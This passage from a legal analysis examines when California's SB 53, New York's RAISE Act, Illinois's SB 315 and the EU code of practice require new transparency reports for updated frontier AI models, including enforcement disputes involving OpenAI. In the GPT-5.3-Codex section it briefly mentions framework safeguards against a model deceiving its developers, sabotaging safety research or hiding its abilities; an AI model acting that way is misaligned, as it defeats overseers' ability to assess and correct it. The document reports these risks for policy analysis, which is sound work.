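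If SB 53 had applied and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded the computation threshold, Google's answer wouldn't have been enough. Google could have drawn the risk summaries from the tests it ran before the launch, but SB 53 requires the developer to publish them by release, so promising a later model card wouldn't have met the deadline. It is also hard to describe a public launch of a company's best model as an evaluation.

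A late report is now one of the easiest violations to spot, because an outsider needs only the release date and the report date. This applies mainly to new models, since outsiders may not know when a company updated an old model without announcing it. The 2025 cases predate the law, so they are evidence that companies sometimes launch models before completing the paperwork, but not that any company has broken SB 53.

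### A report that says little

A developer can meet the deadline and still leave readers uninformed. Nolan and Kahn mention that critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 too short and lacking in detail. SB 53 sets no minimum length, so suppose a large developer publishes the seven basic items and then this:

"We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our framework and found the risk acceptable. No outside evaluators took part. We took all other steps that our framework requires."

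The passage touches on all four required summaries. The developer could add that SB 53 only encourages disclosures that match or exceed "industry best practices", so a report can lawfully be worse than competitors' reports.

The summary in this case probably isn't lawful. A summary has to convey the main points of what it summarises, and this one doesn't identify a single test or result. A reader couldn't tell whether the developer had looked at hacking, biological weapons or both. The penalty provision applies to a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so putting some document online by the deadline isn't enough. The findings also call for reporting that is "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

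It is much harder to say whether a slightly better report would comply. If the developer named its tests and gave each result as "below our threshold", a court might accept that as a summary, even though readers wouldn't learn how far below the threshold the model was. That gap is often what matters for a modified model. If an update raised a model's score on a hacking test from 20% to 65%, and the threshold was 70%, the result would be reported as "below our threshold" both before and after the update.

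The summaries also depend on the framework, because they cover only the assessments that the developer conducted under it. A framework that calls for few tests leads to a short report. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticizes SB 53 more broadly for providing "disclosure of intentions" without verified compliance, since it requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. That is a little too harsh on the release rule, which requires results as well as intentions, but nobody outside the company has to check those results before publication.

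The best-documented complaint about the contents of a report concerns OpenAI. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

It would then give the model a tier from one to three for each. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had already criticised OpenAI in February, pointed out that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers. Forlini reports that the group alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

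OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The Midas Project has a fairly strong argument. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of the cards, the cards may lack "the results of those assessments", which SB 53 requires. If OpenAI never assigned them, it may not have followed its framework. OpenAI's best answer is that its Preparedness ratings give readers the same information under different names. That answer is stronger for cyberattacks and weapons than for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 also lists loss of control as a catastrophic risk. It doesn't list harmful manipulation, so a missing manipulation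 tier would matter only as a possible breach of the framework that sets out the tiers.

The allegation is unproven, but it shows how a company's framework can make it riskier to publish a report with little detail. SB 53 doesn't mention tiers, and OpenAI could have written a framework without them. Once OpenAI had promised them, critics could complain specifically that they were missing.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

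The February dispute was also about a framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, early that month. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. That rating meant the model might make serious cyberattacks easier, especially if someone automated them or used the model at scale.

The framework called for special safeguards at that level, in case a model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

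OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both a High rating for cybersecurity and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI believed, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

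The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't be sure. An earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, its founder, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed, and only requires the company to follow the plan and be honest about it.

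The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Commentators had expected the dispute to become the first test of the law, but searches found no ruling, settlement or penalty arising from it as of early December 2026.

Nobody in the dispute claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish a report on GPT-5.3-Codex, so the release rule was not at issue and the case doesn't help define "new" or "substantially modified". But large developers also write their own criteria for modified models, and the same argument could arise over those.

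Suppose a developer promises in its framework to publish a report for any update that brings "meaningful new capabilities". It then releases an update that is much better at finding software flaws, without publishing a report. When challenged, it says "meaningful" always meant abilities the model had lacked entirely. The developer wrote the word, interprets it and holds the test results that would show whether it applies. An outsider can call the interpretation unconvincing but can't easily disprove it. A criterion such as "a gain of 10 points on our hacking test" leaves much less room for interpretation.

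A court should also give more weight to an interpretation that a developer published months before a release than to one published alongside it. But SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. A company could adopt a looser criterion on Monday, release an improved model without a report on Tuesday, and publish the new criterion four weeks later. Until then, outsiders would be checking the release against a criterion the company no longer used. The company would still have to satisfy subdivision (c), which doesn't depend on the criterion.

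### False statements and silence

SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its ban on such statements about following a framework applies only to large frontier developers. The good-faith exception applies to both bans.

The ban is a useful check on thin reports. A company that writes "we found the risk acceptable" after its own testers concluded the opposite has made a false statement, however short the report. The ban does little to prevent missing reports, because a company that publishes nothing has made no statement. A cautious lawyer could even respond to the ban by advising a company to say as little as possible, though the separate duty to publish the summaries limits how far a large developer can follow that advice.

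Statements made elsewhere, such as in a blog post, must also be true or at least reasonable. A company that announces an update and says it "doesn't change the model's risks" would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable if it had run no tests on the updated model.

### Employees who report a missing document

People who work for the developer are best placed to notice an improper omission. Someone who tests its models for hacking skills, for example, would know that a score had doubled and that no report had followed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, including the release rule.

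If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the hacking tester, but perhaps not an engineer who trained the update or a manager who decided to call it minor. Late amendments removed contractors, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the law for narrowing eligibility this way. The protections also don't cover an employee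 who goes to a journalist.

Employees outside the definition still have some protection, because SB 53 preserves an older section of the Labor Code, 1102.5, and expressly recognises that they can use it when they report violations of the act. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees. The summaries are anonymised and aggregated, so they may show that employees have complained about missing transparency reports without identifying the companies.

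### Who pays, and how much?

A large frontier developer can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Earlier in the bill's passage, the maximum was $10 million. Section 22757.15 covers four kinds of failure:

- not publishing or sending a compliant document
- making a prohibited false statement
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not complying with the developer's own framework

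Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though a customer, a competitor or a group such as the Midas Project can complain to the Attorney General's office.

The penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, even if they fail to publish a required report. This gives a smaller company more room to avoid publishing than any argument about the meaning of "substantially" would.

SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to publish a report whenever a model gains at least 10 points on a hacking test. The developer then releases a version that gains 25 points, publishes no report for 90 days and claims in a blog post that the risks haven't changed, although it knows they have.

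| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole release | 1 | $1 million |
| One for each kind of failure: no report, a broken framework and a false statement | 3 | $3 million |
| One for each day without a report, plus the other two | 92 | $92 million |

Counting each kind of failure as a separate violation fits the text best, because section 22757.15 lists them separately. The developer could object that failing to publish the report and failing to follow its framework are the same omission, and that it shouldn't pay twice. A court could respond by setting a lower penalty for each.

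Counting each day of delay as a separate violation is hard to defend. Legislatures that want daily fines usually provide for them expressly, and SB 53 refers to a failure to publish a document, which suggests one violation per document. A long delay could still make the violation more severe and bring the penalty closer to the maximum. If violations are counted by document, a report that omits three of the four summaries is probably one violation rather than three.

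Once a developer has missed one report, each further update would add to the total, even if the update is small. In the earlier example of a model that gains 4 points with each update, the third update scores 12 points more than the version in the last public report. The fourth and fifth updates are also substantially different from that version, so each needs its own report. If the developer publishes no report for any of the three, it could owe up to $3 million.

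Of these amounts, only the daily one would trouble a leading AI company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large. A company that would lose several million dollars by delaying a release for a week might save money by paying the penalty instead. But it would also face bad publicity, a lawsuit and demands for its internal records, which are probably stronger deterrents than the penalty.

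### Enforcement so far

Searches up to early December 2026 found no case in which the Attorney General had sought an SB 53 penalty over a missing or inadequate transparency report. In late September, however, his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation that included the Hugging Face incident, and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

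On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its precautions. Its first page cites two laws, California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

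The suit matters to enforcement, although it concerns internal testing and doesn't help define "substantially modified." It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even the Attorney General may have trouble getting the test results needed to prove that an update was substantial.

The state isn't limited to SB 53's own penalties. Section 5 preserves remedies under existing law, and the state can use the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, to enforce duties found in other laws. The Attorney General could therefore try suing a smaller frontier developer that publishes no report under that law and ask the court to order publication. The developer would argue that the legislature deliberately limited penalties to large companies. That argument is reasonable against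 a fine but weaker against an order to publish a document that SB 53 plainly requires.

Federal law could remove the reporting duty altogether, because SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that a valid federal rule preempts, or displaces, it. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill supported by companies including OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress in November 2026 but hadn't passed. The bill's effect on California's release rule would depend on whether the final text displaced state reporting duties or only added federal ones.

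## How do other laws decide when a changed model needs a new report?

A company that retrains a frontier model will usually sell the new version in New York, Illinois and Europe as well as California. From 2027, New York and Illinois will use the same undefined phrase as SB 53 to decide whether that version needs a report. The European test depends on whether the change undermines the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks, and it is much clearer about tools and timing.

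### When does the European code require an updated report?

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model's "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, and explains why the company considers them acceptable.

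Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the company listed in advance as one that would undo its justification has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed materially, or will.
- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
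- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate.

The second example mentions "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". A new scaffold can therefore require an updated report even if the weights stay the same, though it probably wouldn't under SB 53. The code also treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model. If a company accepted a model's biological risks because a filter blocked dangerous requests, removing the filter would undermine that justification.

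The code lists a material change in capabilities as a separate ground for an update, whereas Google's two-part test requires both a gain in capability and a possible effect on the justification. So if a model becomes much better at hacking but remains below its danger threshold, a company would find it hard to avoid an update under the code by arguing that the justification still stands. That argument works better for a gain in translation, for example, because the code tells signatories to interpret every measure in light of its aim of managing systemic risk.

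A company that discovers a problem after release has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report, but one that deliberately changes the model must finish both the update and a full risk assessment "before the change is made available on the market". OpenAI's framework adopts the code's test but doesn't include this deadline. The assessment can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but the code still requires more than SB 53, under which developers must summarize whatever assessments their own frameworks call for.

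The public may learn less under the European system than under California's, where everyone gets a summary but no official has to check it. In Europe, the company has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and the code sets no deadline for it. But the AI Office can examine the evidence, because it normally receives the updated report, almost entirely unredacted, within five business days of the company's final approval. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report.

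### The six-month check and "similarly safe or safer" models

The code also requires a company to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each model that is among its most capable on the market. The company can skip the update in three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed since the last report; a more capable model is less than a month away; or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified. OpenAI's framework repeats these exceptions with small changes.

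These exceptions apply only to the scheduled update. A company that deliberately makes a model better at hacking must still make the update required by that change, even if a successor is three weeks away. OpenAI's version of the first exception is looser than the code's because it applies when capabilities haven't *materially* changed.

To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must pass a comparison with a "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model's scores on suitable light benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company also must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk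 materially. If it is uncertain about any of this, it must leave a wide safety margin.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. A model retrained for programming might be similarly safe with respect to biological weapons but not cyberattacks, in which case it would not qualify for the third exception.

Restricting which models can serve as the reference model also limits the problem of small updates that add up. A reference model must have been through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its report, unless the model was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025. A company therefore can't compare each update with the one before it if nobody fully assessed the earlier one. SB 53 has no written rule about which earlier model to use as the baseline.

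### When does someone who modifies a model become its provider?

The tests above apply to a company that is already responsible for a model. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that complement the code and cover companies that modify someone else's model. Under their indicative test, the modifying company counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did.

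Microsoft's rule for fine-tuning uses the same one-third fraction as the guidelines. When the original figure is unknown, it also uses the same fallback that the guidelines set for models with systemic risk.

The guideline covers a case that SB 53 does not. In the earlier example, one company added 4×10^25 operations to another's model of 7×10^25, and neither is a frontier developer in California. In Europe, the company that made the change would become the provider of the modified model and take on a provider's duties, because it used 57% as much computation as the original training.

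A third of the original computation is a reasonable threshold for deciding when someone who modifies another provider's model has contributed enough to take responsibility for it. The Commission doesn't use this threshold to decide when an existing provider must update its report, so a provider that retrains its own model with 1% of the original computation may well need to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6.

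### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (New York State Senate, 2026). The act defines 16 terms, but not "new" or "substantially modified". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

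Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The release trigger is the same, but the framework requirements differ slightly. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, including how it decides that a model is substantially modified. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. California's legislature dropped similar wording in September 2025. A one-sentence criterion for substantial modification might satisfy SB 53 but would be harder to defend in New York. A company that wrote a detailed one for New York would probably publish it for both states.

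New York also has a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the act, so it could fill the gap by explaining what counts as a substantial modification. That may take a while. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire on 21 September, little more than three months before the act takes effect.

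Illinois uses the same trigger in section 10(c) of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act also requires large developers to explain how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", but it doesn't define "substantial", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. It requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare results across versions.

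Lawyers have disagreed about when Illinois's reporting duty begins. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gave 1 January 2028 for both transparency reports and audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 for the act as a whole and 2028 for frameworks and audits. The statute supports an earlier start for transparency reports, because its 2028 date applies to frameworks and audits but not to section 10(c). However, the four risk summaries cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. A large developer will usually already have a framework for California, so it could summarise the assessments made under that one.

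New York and Illinois punish repeated violations more heavily than California does. A large developer there can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If it failed to report three substantial updates and a court counted each as a violation, it could owe up to $7 million, compared with $3 million in California.

### What could Illinois's auditors check?

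From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Under the statute, the audit covers "the requirements of this Section", and section 10 contains the framework, the release trigger, the transparency reports and the ban on false statements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more narrowly, as a check on the act's framework requirements.

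An auditor could therefore ask whether the developer should have published a report on an update that it called minor. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include a list of every version given to customers, the test results before and after each update, and any record of why the developer considered an update too small to report. Outsiders rarely have any of this. The auditor's report must describe material deviations from the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

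The trigger has the same wording in all three states, so an Illinois audit could help California's Attorney General. If the audit finds that a developer missed a required report in Illinois, that would be good evidence that it missed one in California too.

The audits have limits. An auditor might not examine an update until a year after its release, when customers may have moved to another version. The auditor also has to apply an undefined phrase, and may be tempted to check only whether the developer followed its own criterion, even though section 10(c) imposes a separate duty. The act doesn't require a developer to record its reasons for treating an update as minor, so there may be little to inspect. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 proposes third-party verification for that state's law as well.

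### One update under all the rules

Suppose a large frontier developer trained a model with 3×10^26 operations and published the required reports. In March 2027 it trains the model further with 1.5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, or 5% of the original computation, and keeps the product's name. The model's score on a hacking test rises from 20% to 45%, below the developer's danger threshold of 70%.

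| Rule | Is a report required? | Who receives it, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, on the most defensible reading | The public, by the release date |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, on the same reading | The public, by the release date |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, on the same reading | The public, by the release date |
| EU code, Measure 7.6 | Very probably, because post-training has materially changed a relevant capability | The AI Office, after the company finishes the assessment and update, which must happen before release |
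| EU guideline on modifying models | It doesn't apply, because the developer already provides the model | – |

Neither the unchanged name nor the 5% makes a difference under any of these rules. The developer's best argument is that 45% is still well below 70%. In the three states, it could write that argument into its framework as a risk-based criterion, though a court could reject it. In Europe, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why more than doubling the model's score on a hacking test wasn't a material change.

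The result is different if another company downloads the model and makes the same improvement. In Europe, that company wouldn't become the provider, because 5% is far below the one-third threshold. In the three states, it wouldn't be a frontier developer unless it already qualified through another model. If it didn't, it would owe no report under any of these laws, even though its version would be just as good at hacking.

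### Should the trigger be a number or a standard?

A computation threshold would miss this update. The developer used half of the 3×10^25 operations at which the vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as new, and much less than a third of the original total. These thresholds could also catch harmless updates. If the developer used 1.2×10^26 operations to teach the model recent news, the update would exceed both, even if the model could do little that it couldn't do before.

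Thresholds also go out of date. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given improvement each year, an improvement that takes 5% of the original computation now will take 1.25% in two years. A legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover such improvements, and each cut would also bring in more trivial updates. Reports on those updates would add little, and readers might miss the few reports that mattered. A phrase such as "substantially modified" can adapt to new methods without an amendment.

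The case for a fixed threshold is that two people with the same records should reach the same answer. Nobody can reinterpret "10^26 operations" after a release, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with the ambiguous wording in its framework. A company's engineers also know in advance which updates will need a report, so they can plan the tests.

But developers don't have to publish their training computation, so the public couldn't tell whether an update had passed a computation threshold, though an auditor or the Attorney General could. A threshold based on test scores would be better for the public, because people with access to the model could rerun the test and compare the result with the last report. The capability trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose would work partly in this way. A test-score threshold is less helpful for dangerous skills, because the public version's refusals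 and filters would interfere with an outsider's hacking test and make the model look weaker than it is.

An imprecise standard is easier to enforce if the law requires a report by default. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would require a safety protocol and a transparency report for a release unless the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated. "Material" is no more precise than "substantially", but a company that published nothing would need a reason for expecting no material difference. Under SB 53, someone who challenges a missing report has to show that the change was substantial.

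The best rule is probably a numerical threshold that always triggers a report, with the open standard still applying below it. For example, a gain of 10 points on a named hacking test could be enough by itself, and a smaller gain could still count if the model also refused fewer dangerous requests. This rule would sometimes require an unnecessary report, but an addendum can fit on a page, and missing an update like the one in the example would be much worse. SB 53 already lets a developer write such a threshold into its framework, where it would be binding, but gives it little incentive to do so.

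### Reports on a fixed schedule

A law could avoid much of this argument by requiring a report every few months, whether or not the model has changed substantially. Anyone could tell from the due date whether a report was late. A scheduled report would also cover a series of small updates, because it would describe the model as it was on the reporting date.

The weakness of a fixed schedule is that reports can come late. If updates come at random times, the average wait for the next report is half the interval, or three months on a six-month schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so customers might stop using a model before the report on it appeared. A company that updated a model every three weeks could release eight versions between reports. Shorter intervals would reduce the delay, but safety staff would spend more time rewriting documents about models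 that had barely changed.

Scheduled reports therefore work better as a backstop to reports at release than as a replacement for them. The European code uses them this way, but they go to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

The three American laws require regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but these don't have to cover updates released to customers. It would be useful for developers to also publish a short list, every three months, of the updates they considered too minor for a report, with test scores for each. They would already have most of the information, and readers could see when several minor updates had added up to a large one.

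California would probably need a new law to require such a list, because no agency has general power to make rules under SB 53. New York's new office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency, so it could try to require the list by regulation. If it succeeded, Californians could also read the lists for models that developers sell in both states.
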